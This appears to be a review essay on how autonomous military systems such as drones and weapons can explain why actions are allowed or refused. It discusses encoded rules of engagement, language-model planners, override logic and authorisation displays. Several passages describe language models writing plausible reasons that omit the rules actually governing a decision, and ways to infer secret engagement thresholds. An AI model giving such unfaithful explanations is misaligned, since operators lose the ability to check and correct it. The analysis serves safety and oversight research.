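Sometimes nobody can consult a commander because the system is deep under water or acts within milliseconds. For such cases, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that the commander sign an "advance control directive" before the mission, modelled on the medical directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The commander would prepare the directive in simulation with legal advisers and technical experts. The simulation would slow down fast operations, such as cyber defence, and speed up slow ones, such as long undersea patrols, so that people could judge each decision at a human pace.

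A directive would cover the missions it authorises and their limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also have to cover inaction. For instance, somebody has to decide beforehand whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat should reveal its position to help. When contact resumes, the system would give the commander a record of what it did.

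The medical comparison also counts against the idea. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few plans account for those changes. War is similarly hard to predict. Devitt answers that autonomous systems, unlike patients, can be limited to functions that people can plan for.

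*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea in software. Under its "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", an independent registry would link every AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation, and the documents that set the system's authority would be executable. A military planner would write a mission plan in the usual format for orders and pair its paragraphs with rules, each stating a condition, the act permitted or forbidden, and any notice required. A component called the legal interlock would then allow an action, refuse it or refer it to a named commander.

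The paragraph and the rule are paired like the governor's descriptions and logical forms, but here an officer approves both, so someone is answerable if they don't match. An officer who cannot read the rule still has to rely on the paragraph alone.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate the design with a fictional exercise in which a rescue drone flies through mountains and loses its link. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone, which blocks any manoeuvre outside them with or without contact. The drone's authority ends when it reaches a limit set in the plan, such as the edge of an area or the end of a period. If headquarters withdraws that authority earlier, the withdrawal takes effect only when the link returns. Until then, the operator's screen could show that the drone has no authority while the drone continues to operate under the old authorisation.

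Blycha and colleagues are running a version of the architecture in simulation on a supercomputer to compare the harm AI agents cause under it with the harm they cause under existing controls. They have not yet reported results. They describe the architecture's ability to prevent certain failures as a design claim that still needs a formal specification, and they leave its use in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

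### Giving the rules to a language model

A language model can read rules in English, which might make translation into logic unnecessary. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tried this at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots. They wrote ten rules of engagement (ROE), ten rules on procedure and ten on what each machine can do. Each rule has a number and a priority of "critical", "high" or "medium". For example, ROE-01 forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and ROE-05 bars operators from overriding the ROE.

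When a command arrives, a search program ranks the rules by how closely their wording resembles the command. The program passes the top three to the model, along with each machine's position and status. The model returns a list of actions with a short reason. The same model, under different instructions, then checks whether the plan follows the rules. If the plan passes, the machines carry it out.

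Solanki and colleagues gave ten commands to each of four small models that can run on an ordinary processor. They scored the results both leniently, by using the judge's verdict, and strictly, by counting only exact compliance.

- Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded every time on both scores and took 4.2 seconds on average.
- Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 80% of missions on the lenient score and 70% on the strict one.
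- Mistral-7B failed half of the missions about restoring normal coverage, and passed the rest on the lenient score.
- Qwen-2.5-7B was the slowest, at 6.8 seconds. It failed every mission with an unknown vehicle, several events at once or a conflict with policy.

Many of the failures left gates unguarded. One command was to send all assets to the east gate immediately, although a rule requires at least one machine at every gate. Some models sent several machines to the east gate and left other gates uncovered, which could still count as a success under the lenient score.

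Ten commands are too few to show that any model is reliable, and a model that judges its own plans may repeat its mistakes. The results are also weak evidence about larger models. But some of the weaknesses are in the encoding, so a better model would not fix them.

The search step is the most serious of these problems. Whether a rule matters depends on the situation, which the wording of a command may not reflect. When an unknown vehicle approached the west gate, the program retrieved rules on inspecting vehicles, identifying people and restricted zones. It left out ROE-01 and ROE-10, although both have "critical" priority and ROE-10 requires defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous. Because the model never received the most important rule, it could give the operator a sensible reason that omitted it.

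The priorities also fail to settle conflicts. One rule requires a machine at every gate at all times, while another forbids redeploying all the machines unless a confirmed threat requires it. Both have "high" priority, so the list does not determine which rule prevails if such a threat appears. The harbour notation would need only one more line to settle this.

The same rule number can refer to different rules. In a simplified sample prompt, ROE-07 is an instruction to protect access points to restricted zones, but in the full list it forbids entering those zones unless there is a verified threat. An operator who saw "ROE-07" in an explanation and looked it up could find a different rule from the one the model had used.

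*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) gives the language model a smaller job, which is to assign each drone a role, such as reconnaissance, with a one-sentence justification. Conventional control software then turns the role into limits on how the drone moves, so the model does not control the drone directly. But the justification explains only the role, so if a drone stopped short, its operator would still not know which limit had stopped it.

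### Terms that resist definition

All these designs need conditions that software can check, but some central military terms may have none. No checklist of signs is conclusive proof of hostile intent, and ROE-01 does not define what would confirm it. Proportionality is even harder to define because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Devitt describes proportionality as the commander's own assessment of the circumstances, although courts have developed a more objective test based on a "reasonable military commander".

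The objection is sound for these terms, but many rules do not contain them. Software can check a boundary, a time limit or whether an approval is present, and such rules cause many of the refusals that puzzle operators. Designers have tried to work around the vagueness in the other rules.

Some approaches replace vague terms with numbers. The ethical governor rates the military importance of a target from 1 to 5 and expected civilian damage as none, low, medium or high, and a grid shows which combinations are acceptable. Arkin and colleagues invented the values for their demonstration. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, divide the law on targeting into tests and variables for a hypothetical system. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models in military decisions, uses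 military practice to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm.

Software that applies a grid or a threshold can show exactly how it reached its answer, but not why the limit is where it is. In the governor's convoy test, the drone chose a release position that spared a hospital and an apartment building but might have killed the people in a taxi. The target's importance was 2, which allows "low" civilian damage. An operator who read "civilian damage: low" would not guess that this could include deaths. The operator would need to see the estimate behind the word and the name of whoever set the limit.

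Other designs refer the question to a person. Blycha and colleagues leave proportionality, and the distinction between military targets and civilians, to the commander and the legal officer. In that case there is no decision to explain yet, so the operator needs the facts they must weigh under the rule, such as who is near the target and how certain the system is about it.

Referral also needs a trigger, which can be as vague as the original term. To apply ROE-10, the model must first classify someone's intent as ambiguous, which takes much the same judgement as identifying hostile intent. If it wrongly classifies the intent as clear, it won't refer the case to the operator, and the log may not show that the case was ambiguous.

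The remaining option is to choose missions in which the vague terms hardly arise. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. Before launching a torpedo, the commander judges from the information available that the ship is a lawful target, and the weapon only has to find it. If the ship has since surrendered, the torpedo may still meet every encoded condition, and a list of those conditions would not show the surrender. An explanation for such a mission should therefore also state any assumptions the commander made that the system cannot check.

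## How can a system work out why an action is allowed or refused?

Software that applies encoded rules doesn't necessarily record the reason for its answer. Researchers have found several ways to recover the reason, and a slightly worse version of the harbour drone's situation can be used to test them. The duty officer's approval is still 42 minutes old, over the 30-minute limit, but the nearest swimmer is now 80 metres away instead of 150. When the operator asks the drone to follow the boat into the restricted zone, two conditions now forbid it. The drone must also back away from the swimmer, whatever the operator asks.

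### Tracing the rules that applied

The easiest method is for the software to keep a record while it decides. It takes the rules, the facts and the requested action as input, checks each rule's conditions against the facts, notes which rules apply and combines them into a decision. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), a paper on computer access control, describes one way to combine them, which is to grant a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. The software then outputs the rule that allowed or denied the action.

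This way of combining rules would suit the port only with the priorities described earlier. Without them, the general ban on entry would block the drone even if it had a current approval.

The method fails when the software refuses an action because no rule allowed it, since the record then contains no rule to report. *Cue* (2010) describes a solution for access rules written in XACML, a standard language for them. The software translates the rules into a logic programming language, reruns the refused request as a query, and identifies the conditions that failed. For the drone, it would check the rule that permits entry and find that its condition, a current approval, is not met. Software that stops at the first failed condition to save time would not go on to check for the swimmer.

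A logical proof is a more complete kind of trace. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, present a procedure for a logic of choices and obligations. Given a claim such as "this choice complies with the agent's duties", it produces either a step-by-step proof or a counter-model, a possible situation where the rules and facts hold but the claim is false. The procedure can also check whether an agent can still fulfil all its duties together. Lyon and van Berkel accept that logical methods may not be the best choice when decisions must be fast. A proof is also long, so it would suit a legal adviser better than an operator.

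### Finding the smallest conflict

Sometimes a robot cannot obey all of its orders together, even though each is reasonable by itself. A trace helps little here because no single rule causes the conflict. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that lets non-experts give a robot orders in ordinary English. If the robot can carry out the orders, the system generates a controller that provably does so. If it can't, the system looks for a short explanation of the cause.

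*Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, a longer paper by much the same team (Lignos, Raman and colleagues), explains the steps. The software takes the orders and a map as input. It translates the orders into linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and it records which words produced which formula. If no controller exists, the software removes one requirement and checks whether the task has become possible. If it has, that requirement is part of the conflict and the software puts it back. Otherwise, the software leaves it out. It repeats this test for each requirement. The requirements that remain form a minimal conflict, meaning that the robot cannot meet all of them together but could meet the rest if the user dropped any one. The full set of orders may still contain other conflicts. The software then uses its record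 to turn the conflicting formulas back into English.

In many cases, a program called a SAT solver is faster. It checks whether any sequence of actions obeys the orders for one step, then two, and so on. If no sequence of a given length does, the robot is bound to get stuck, and the solver returns a minimal set of orders that clash. A robot can also fail without getting stuck if it can obey its restrictions forever but never reach its goal, as when a drone waits outside a zone it may not enter.

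In one example, a hospital robot has four orders: keep the camera on at all times, don't use it in restricted areas, avoid the lounge, and start in the central hall, which is restricted. The software lists all four as the cause of the conflict. The order to avoid the lounge matters because the lounge is unrestricted and next to the hall, so without that order the robot could turn on its camera while moving there. A person reading the orders could easily overlook this.

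Other conflicts depend on what people near the robot do. A robot ordered to follow its user and avoid the kitchen can obey both orders until the user walks into the kitchen. For these cases, Lignos and colleagues provide a game in which the user plays the robot and the software controls the environment, choosing events to make the robot fail. When the user attempts a forbidden move, the game shows which order forbids it. An operator could use such a game before a mission to find out where the rules will stop a drone.

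The main weakness is that the software finds only one conflict at a time. When a robot had to deliver meals to six patient rooms but stay out of public areas, the software explained only why the robot could not reach the first room. In the harbour drone example, if the software removes the approval rule first, entry is still impossible because of the swimmer, so it discards the approval rule as irrelevant. It then removes the swimmer rule, finds that entry is possible, and reports the swimmer as the only obstacle. If it tested the rules in the opposite order, it would report only the missing approval. Both reports are true and minimal, but an operator who acted on either would get a second refusal.

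*Why Can't You Do That HAL?* explains why a task has no solution by using simplified versions of the planning problem to generate reasons short enough for people to understand.

### Finding the smallest change

An operator who wants the drone to enter the zone needs to know everything that must change first. To work this out, software needs the rules and facts, plus information about what can change and how easily.

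Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, describe the logic for robots that follow ethical principles. If a plan contains two bad actions, each is a "sufficient reason" to reject it. Software that reports only one has told the truth, but removing that action would not make the plan acceptable. The software therefore collects all the sufficient reasons and finds the smallest set that includes something from each. For the drone, the lapsed approval and the nearby swimmer are each sufficient for a refusal, so the set must contain both:

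| Approval under 30 minutes old? | Swimmer at least 100 metres away? | Zone entry |
|---|---|---|
| No (42 minutes) | No (80 metres) | Refused |
| Yes | No | Refused |
| No | Yes | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The system will keep refusing the action until every failed condition is fixed. If the screen names only the lapsed approval, the operator will get a new approval from the duty officer and then receive a second refusal. With five failed conditions, they could get five refusals in a row. A better message would be: "Zone entry refused for two reasons. Approval lapsed 12 minutes ago; the duty officer can renew it. A swimmer is 80 metres away; the minimum is 100."

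Even this leaves out the timing. A new approval lasts 30 minutes, so if the operator calls at once and the swimmer takes 35 minutes to leave, the approval will have lapsed again. The operator should wait to call until the swimmer has almost gone, or find a route that stays 100 metres away. The table can't show this because it treats each condition as true or false.

When there are hundreds of rules, checking every combination takes too long. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) speeds up the search in computer access control by arranging the rules as a tree. Each branching point tests one attribute, such as a person's role or department. A request moves down the tree until it reaches a permission, or is refused because no branch matches. After a refusal, the software starts from that point and searches nearby branches for a permission. Each attribute has a score for how hard it is to change,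 and the software looks for the easiest set of changes.

The search worked best when the tree first tested the attributes that are hardest to change. On a small set of hospital rules, it then found a solution for every refused request in about 0.04 milliseconds, with 1.4 changes on average. On a larger artificial set, it took about 2.4 milliseconds and needed four changes on average. The requests in the artificial set were random, so real users' requests would probably need fewer changes. Still, refusals with several causes may be common enough that naming only the first cause is a poor design.

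The results depend on the costs, which someone has to set. Chowdary and Sural suggest low default costs for environmental conditions, reasoning that these change often and the system controls them. That may be true of an office network, but a port does not control where people swim, so with these defaults the software could rank moving a swimmer as easier than making a phone call.

Software that scores possible changes without considering the purpose of a rule can also give strange advice. In one of Chowdary and Sural's examples, the software refuses a manager with medium security clearance and suggests lowering the clearance to "low", because the rule for managers requires low clearance. With a weapon, the best-scoring change might be to relabel the target as hostile. Designers therefore need to mark which facts an operator may correct but not choose. According to Chowdary and Sural, *Cue*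 already distinguishes attributes that can change from those that can't.

### Comparing the chosen course with an alternative

Operators may also ask about a whole course of action, such as why a drone went round a zone instead of through it. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that answers such questions by constructing the alternative course and counting the rules it would break. The method needs a ranked set of rules, a model of what each action does, and the course the robot took.

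Their example is a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has two rules, written here for any item *o*:

- **Higher priority:** G ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)). It must always be false that the robot leaves while holding an item it has not bought.
- **Lower priority:** F(leave ∧ holding(*o*)). The robot must eventually leave while holding the item.

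G means "always", F means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The severity of a violation is the number of items for which the rule fails. No reduction in violations of the lower-priority rule can justify breaking the higher-priority one.

| Course | Items taken without paying | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave the glasses | 0 | 1 |
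| Buy the watch and take the glasses without paying | 1 | 0 |

The robot bought the glasses. If the user asks why it did not leave with everything, the software constructs the third course and answers that it would have broken a more important rule. The user can then ask which rule, and how the robot would have done it. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, the software finds the second course, which costs the same, and answers that avoiding the purchase would not have broken more important rules. This answer could be useful to an operator, because it shows that the rules leave the choice open and that the operator can redirect the system. The software also corrects mistaken questions, such as why the robot bought nothing, and identifies impossible requests.

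The method assumes that the result of every action is certain. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that, in a less predictable world, the software might have to construct many alternatives instead of one. It would have to do so in a harbour, where boats and swimmers move unpredictably. The method also assumes that the robot chose the best course its rules allowed, so it has no answer when an alternative was better, which operators often suspect when they ask "why".

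### Showing which rule prevailed

When rules conflict, an operator may need to know which one won and why. Argumentation is a branch of logic that treats each chain of rules as an argument and works out which arguments survive attack by others. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, apply it to the design of self-driving cars. Their software takes in facts, rules and a ranking of principles, with each legal rule tied to a principle. It builds every argument it can and finds those that contradict each other. An argument that attacks another defeats it unless the attacker ranks lower. The software accepts a set of arguments if no member defeats another and the set defeats every argument that defeats a member.

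Yu and Lu imagine a future law that gives the only passenger in a self-driving car the responsibilities of a driver. One rule permits passengers to be drunk, while another requires drivers to be sober. The principle behind the second rule ranks higher, so the passenger must be sober. The explanation consists of the rule about lone passengers, the rule that drivers must be sober, and the principle behind the sobriety rule.

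Yu and Lu's definition of an explanation includes only the winning side of a conflict between rules, even though their software has to identify the conflict and compare the priorities to reach its answer. The explanation therefore leaves out the defeated rule, which a drunk passenger would probably bring up first. Yu and Lu themselves state that a legal explanation should give reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

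The omission would matter in the harbour example. If the duty officer renews the approval while the swimmer is still 80 metres away, the drone may not enter, because the swimmer rule has priority. If the screen shows only the swimmer rule, the operator may suspect that the new approval never reached the drone, and call again. The message "Approval received, but the swimmer rule overrides it" would prevent this.

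Argumentation also needs a ranking that puts one conflicting rule above the other. At the simulated checkpoint described earlier, two conflicting rules both had "high" priority, so each would defeat the other. In such cases, Yu and Lu use the designer's own preference to choose between the rules. The explanation should then state that the choice came from the designer's preference, because an operator might otherwise assume that it came from the law.

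### Tests with people

Few of these methods come with evidence that their explanations help anyone. Lignos and colleagues had inexperienced users give orders to a simulated search-and-rescue robot, and the system understood 94.1% of 559 commands, but the study didn't test whether the users understood the system.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested their explanations on 89 people recruited online. They read five short dialogues with the shopping robot in one of three versions. The full version used the method's own output. A vague version, which the researchers wrote by hand, gave answers such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules" without naming any. A third version gave the same information as the full one but stated the rules in near-literal logic, for example "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". After each dialogue, participants rated their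 agreement with three statements on a five-point scale.

People who read the full version agreed more strongly that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. Both ratings were clearly higher than for each of the other versions. The version people read accounted for 25% of the variation in the first rating and 28% in the second, but only 12% in the rating of trust. Kasenberg and colleagues report that their hypothesis about trust was confirmed. However, trust was significantly higher for the full version only when compared with the logical version (p = .004). The difference from the vague version fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .060).

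The ratings also do not show whether participants understood the robot, because they did not have to predict what it would do next. They rated the vague and logical versions about equally, which suggests that detailed reasons in unreadable language may be worth little more than no reasons.

Krarup and colleagues did ask for predictions. Their participants first read about the trolley problem, in which a man can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A robot then gave its judgement, based on one of three principles:

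- **Deontology:** avoid actions that are bad in themselves.
- **Utilitarianism:** bring about the best outcome.
- **Do no harm:** do not cause a bad outcome.

Half of the groups read only a judgement about pulling the lever. The others read a contrastive explanation, which added a judgement about doing nothing. All participants then rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts in a new case, where the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge.

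The predictions differed strongly between principles. For example, people who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing the man than the other groups did. Participants had evidently applied something from the explanations to a new case. But every group received an explanation, so the study cannot show how much better any explanation was than none.

The contrastive form made no significant difference, and the two largest effects had p-values of .065 and .07. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may draw the contrast themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information. The do-no-harm principle may be the exception, because people who read the shorter version seemed less able to work out that doing nothing was permissible. A contrast might therefore be worth the extra words on an operator's screen mainly when the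 operator could not easily infer it.

The sample sizes in the paper do not agree. Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people and report that 245 remained after they excluded those who took less than three minutes or more than 30. But the six groups they list have 41, 37, 40, 44, 39 and 41 members, which adds up to 242. The paper's statistics are also consistent with 242, because four ratings per person make 968, and subtracting the 24 combinations of group and verdict gives 944, the figure in the paper's tests. Three missing people would hardly change the results. A larger concern is that the 944 suggests the analysis treated each person's four ratings as independent, which can make weak effects look stronger than they are.

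### Whether the text matches the decision

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. All the methods above derive their reasons from the rules, and most then fill in sentence templates. Alternatively, a language model can write the explanation after the decision is made. Its text may be easier to read, but it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

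Chowdary and Sural raise this concern about LLMAC, a 2026 access control system that uses a language model to explain its decisions. They argue that the explanations come from statistical inference instead of reasoning about the structure of the rules, and are not guaranteed to suggest the smallest change. They did not measure how often the explanations are wrong, so their argument is only grounds for caution. The simulated checkpoint is a more concrete warning because its language model wrote reasons for its plans without ever having received the most important rule.

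When a separate rule engine makes the decision, software can check the explanation. If the explanation gives the lapsed approval as the reason, the software can run the rules again with a current approval. If the result is still a refusal, as it would be with the swimmer at 80 metres, the explanation is incomplete. This check is harder when the language model also makes the decision, because its answer may change between runs.

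Text derived from the rules can be wrong too. The shopping robot's second rule amounts to leaving with as many items as possible, but Kasenberg and colleagues' software words it as leaving with "everything", a simplification they made to keep the sentences short. A robot that bought all it could afford therefore appears to have broken an absolute duty. In Yu and Lu's example, the principle about drivers first refers to controlling the car and watching the road, but becomes a duty to stay sober in the finished explanation. Chowdary and Sural's example includes the advice that the refused manager could gain access by moving from human resources to finance, but none of the three rules they list would allow that access.

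The most literal text does not work well either, since people rated Kasenberg and colleagues' logical version poorly. One compromise would be to derive the reasons from the rules, have a language model improve the wording, and use software to check that the new text keeps every rule, value and name from the original. A person would still have to check for wrongly encoded rules.

### Protecting secret rules

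A good explanation of a refusal reveals part of the rules, and some rules are secret. If an enemy learned how close a boat may come before a drone treats it as a threat, its crews could stay just outside that distance. "What-if" questions make the problem worse, because they let people test the rules without taking the action. If a hidden limit is a whole number of metres between 1 and 128, someone can find it with seven yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time.

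In computer access control, *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) describes a system called Know. It is meant for permissions that depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room, where a refusal without explanation is especially confusing. Know represents the rules as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no tests in which every path ends in permission or refusal. It uses costs to choose relevant advice on how to gain access. A "meta-policy", a set of rules about the rules, limits what that advice may reveal. A port that used such a system could tell its own staff that the approval had lapsed, but tell a contractor only to call the duty officer.

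Secrecy reduces the number of refusals that software can explain. Chowdary and Sural measured this on artificial data by hiding a growing share of the conditions and discarding any explanation that depended on a hidden one:

| Share of conditions visible | Refusals the software could explain |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 100% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 30% or less | 0% |

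The remaining explanations also became less useful. With half of the conditions hidden, the suggested changes required about 60% more effort on average than with none hidden, because the software could no longer mention some of the easier changes.

Hidden conditions are especially awkward when an action fails for two reasons. Suppose the swimmer rule were secret. Chowdary and Sural's method would give no explanation, because every route to permission involves that rule. *Cue* reveals a failed condition only if its meta-policy permits, so it could report the lapsed approval but not the swimmer, which would again lead the operator to a second refusal. A safer message would be "Approval has lapsed, and another condition also fails. Contact the duty officer." This reveals that a hidden rule exists, but so would the second refusal.

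Withholding reasons can also weaken security. Xu et al. (2017) found that many system administrators resolved refused access to computer systems by trial and error, and often granted more access than the person needed. Xu et al. argue that a lack of adequate feedback is a fundamental cause. A commander who receives only "refused" from a drone could similarly request a much broader rule than the mission requires.

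## What do existing authorisation displays show?

The Authority Pathway display shows a drone crew how far it has got through the steps and permissions it needs before it may fire a weapon. Defence Research and Development Canada designed it after a simulator trial in January 2015 in which one of two crews attacked a target without considering the rules of engagement.

### The 2015 simulator trial

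Ten members of the Canadian Armed Forces took part at a US Air Force laboratory. They formed two crews of six, with two people serving in both. Each crew had a pilot, a payload operator who worked the sensors, two image specialists and two specialists in intercepted radio signals. All had at least a year's experience in their roles, and they had one day to learn the simulator.

Before the mission, the crews received a briefing on the weather, the intelligence and the ROE. Their task was to search a coastal city for the leader of insurgents threatening a Canadian consulate, then watch over a convoy and support two strikes. The risk to civilians was high.

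Crew A struck a target without considering the rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict. It did not check for possible collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) before the strike or assess the damage afterwards. It also kept its camera on a fighter jet's target while attackers hit the convoy the crew was supposed to be watching.

The briefing had already given the crew its rules, so another copy of the list would probably not have helped. The participants suggested a shared screen showing which permissions they needed for an attack and which they already had. DRDC developed the Authority Pathway from that idea. But the missing display was only one of the crew's problems. A drone expert who observed the trial rated crew A "poor" or "very poor" at monitoring, coordination and resolving conflicts. The pilots were supposed to command the crews, but came from a non-combat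 unit and did not take the lead. Crew members also knew different amounts of doctrine, and the expert recommended more training in it.

### How the Authority Pathway works

The display divides an attack into ten steps, which begin once the crew has found a possible target. In condensed form, the crew does the following:

1. It completes a checklist to confirm the target's identity.
2. It asks an outside commander, the "tasking authority", to authorise the use of force.
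3. It plans the attack and estimates the collateral damage.
4. It reports that it is ready and asks the tasking authority to authorise the weapon's release.
5. It marks the target with a laser, if necessary, and fires.

The crew must keep the target in view throughout.

The first version of the display showed each step as a large block of colour, green if complete and red if not. Later versions used orange instead of red. The latest completed step pulsed, and each completed step had a time stamp. People could read the blocks from across a room. Under this design, the weapon could not fire until every necessary confirmation was in place.

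Everyone sees the same status board, but what they can do with it depends on their role. Crew members can open a step for more detail, ask a colleague to do something, or set a reminder. Only the crew commander can confirm a checklist and send a request to the tasking authority, who can read the checklist before granting or refusing the request. Experimenters have their own view, where they can mark events for later review, such as the crew losing sight of the target.

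When the tasking authority refuses a request, it flags the checklist items that are incomplete, missing or inadequate, and can add instructions for correcting them. Suppose a crew asks to release a weapon but has not checked a building beside the target. The tasking authority returns the request with that item flagged, and the commander can ask the image specialists to check the building. The crew knows why the tasking authority refused, what to fix and who will decide next.

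The tasking authority writes this explanation, so its quality depends on how carefully they write it. A checklist also has no item for some reasons, such as the upcoming diplomatic action in the *Sanremo Handbook*'s sanctions case. The crew would learn of such a reason only if the tasking authority typed it into the instructions.

The colours leave out some of the facts an operator needs. On a board like this, the harbour drone's lapsed approval would still appear as a green block showing when the duty officer gave it. The designer could make the block turn orange after 30 minutes, but someone has to specify a colour change for every step that can lapse, including those that depend on keeping the target in view.

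A later version of the ground station showed the board on the same screen as the requirements for the next step, a map, the sensor picture, a summary of the crew's text chat and a list of the ROE in force. The operator therefore had both the rules and an account of the current attack. The checklists connected the two by taking the crew through the rules relevant to its mission.

The rules can change in flight. A crew might spend hours watching a suspect's house and then get a call from soldiers under fire. Responding to that call involves different steps and different rules of engagement. DRDC wanted the display to switch to the new set, either automatically or when the crew changed it by hand. The crew would then need to notice that a step it had learned to expect was gone.

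The early design left most judgements to people. For example, the software would show a map and raise alerts to help an operator decide whether an area was free of civilians and friendly forces. A later version also checked each planned attack against rules that programmers had entered in advance. If the attack failed the check, the software refused it and suggested an alternative, such as a non-lethal weapon, to the tasking authority.

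DRDC's designers argued that the operator did not need to know how this process worked. That is reasonable for the arithmetic, but not for the facts that went into it. An operator who learns only that the damage estimate failed cannot tell whether the weapon is too powerful or the map shows a school in the wrong place. The suggested alternative gives the operator another action to take, but does not help them find an error in those facts.

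The designers warned that too many alerts could overwhelm a crew, and that crews that relied on the checklists might struggle in a multinational force that lacked them. They also thought radio could sometimes work better than a formal request when a target might disappear within moments.

### The 2018 exercise

DRDC tried out the Authority Pathway in November 2018 at Autonomous Warrior, a large exercise in Australia. Engineers had built it into a system that combined technology from several allied countries to control many uncrewed vehicles at once.

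Seven military experts evaluated the combined system. In some trials, they watched an experienced operator direct real and simulated vehicles. In others, they took turns operating simulated vehicles to protect a site from intruders. The Authority Pathway tracked which vehicles the planning software was considering for an attack and estimated the collateral damage automatically.

Four of the seven experts named it among the system's top three strengths. One called it "the most trustworthy of the whole thing", and another valued that it would not let an operator attack by accident "before you have permission".

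The evidence from the exercise is too weak to support the conclusion of DRDC's researchers that it clearly demonstrated the display's effectiveness. No comparison group did the same work without the display. The experts rated their trust in the combined system on seven scales, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not score its parts separately. The only results about the Authority Pathway itself are the experts' comments, which mostly praise its prompts, its clear view of progress and its block on unauthorised attacks. All three features could prevent mistakes even if the operator never understood the reason for a refusal.

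### Five designs compared

The responsibility advisor, from the American team that developed the ethical governor, asks operators to accept responsibility for a mission and for any override. The prototype display for RECITAL, a language that combines rules, intent and authority, shows a mission in layers of detail. MIRIAM is a chat program for people who supervise underwater vehicles. Consumer drones show warnings about restricted zones.

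| Design | Why is it allowed? | Why is it refused? | What would change that? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority Pathway | Completed steps and approvals | The unfinished step or flagged item | Instructions for correcting the request | The tasking authority |
| Responsibility advisor | The obligations in force | The prohibitions in the way, or the lack of an obligation | An override | Two authorised people |
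| RECITAL display | The mission's purpose and background | Rules and limits, in the deeper layers | Alternative plans, if someone prepared them | Whoever controls the vehicle at that time |
| MIRIAM | Likely reasons, with a level of confidence | The same | Only what the operator can infer | No answer in the published examples |
| Basic zone warning | No answer | The location | Flying elsewhere | No answer |

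### Accepting responsibility before a mission

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a responsibility advisor that starts before launch. The operator first enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The software checks these details, and the operator chooses from missions that a commander has approved. The software then shows the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, and the operator must accept each one. It follows each obligation with background material, including news stories about similar cases and the relevant laws of war. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

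Unlike other rules, prohibitions appear in the software only if they have changed since the operator's training, on the assumption that the operator already knows the rest. This keeps the briefing short, but an operator who has forgotten an old prohibition gets no reminder before launch, even though prohibitions are the rules most likely to cause a puzzling refusal.

If the operator wants to override the robot's refusal to fire, the software lists each prohibition the attack would violate, with an explanation that can include the text of the law. It can also warn that no obligation calls for the attack, so the operator can tell when a refusal comes from a missing rule. The operator must tick off each violation, and a second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also authorise the override. The software then notifies higher authorities and legal counsel. By contrast, one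 operator can stop an attack at once, without reading anything first.

The design treats a refusal mainly as something to override or accept. In the governor's cemetery test, the prohibition would have ended once the enemy soldiers had moved away from the graves. An operator who knew this could have kept watching. The advisor's explanation would have named the prohibition, but the design has no step for working out what change in the facts would lift it.

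The override logic also needs a careful display. Arkin and colleagues define an override as reversing whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | The weapon can fire |
| May fire | Off | The weapon can fire |
| May fire | On | The weapon cannot fire |

Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator switches on the override to stop it. An ambulance then arrives, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the table gives "the weapon can fire", even though the operator tried to stop the attack and the governor no longer permits it. The requirement for a second person should prevent this, but only if the software treats the new situation as a new override. A screen that showed only "override on" would look the same before and after the ambulance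 arrived. Separate controls for stopping and ordering an attack would avoid the problem. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the advisor as having both a negative override, like a big red button, and a positive one.

The team had built only part of the advisor when it reported a test. An experimenter played an inexperienced user and went through two missions based on real events. One was the cemetery case, and in the other, a helicopter crew had shot three men who were planting a bomb and then received an order to kill the one who survived. The software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. This showed that the program worked, but not that a real operator would read the text or act on it. Arkin and colleagues were running further experiments on whether the advice made people follow the rules more closely.

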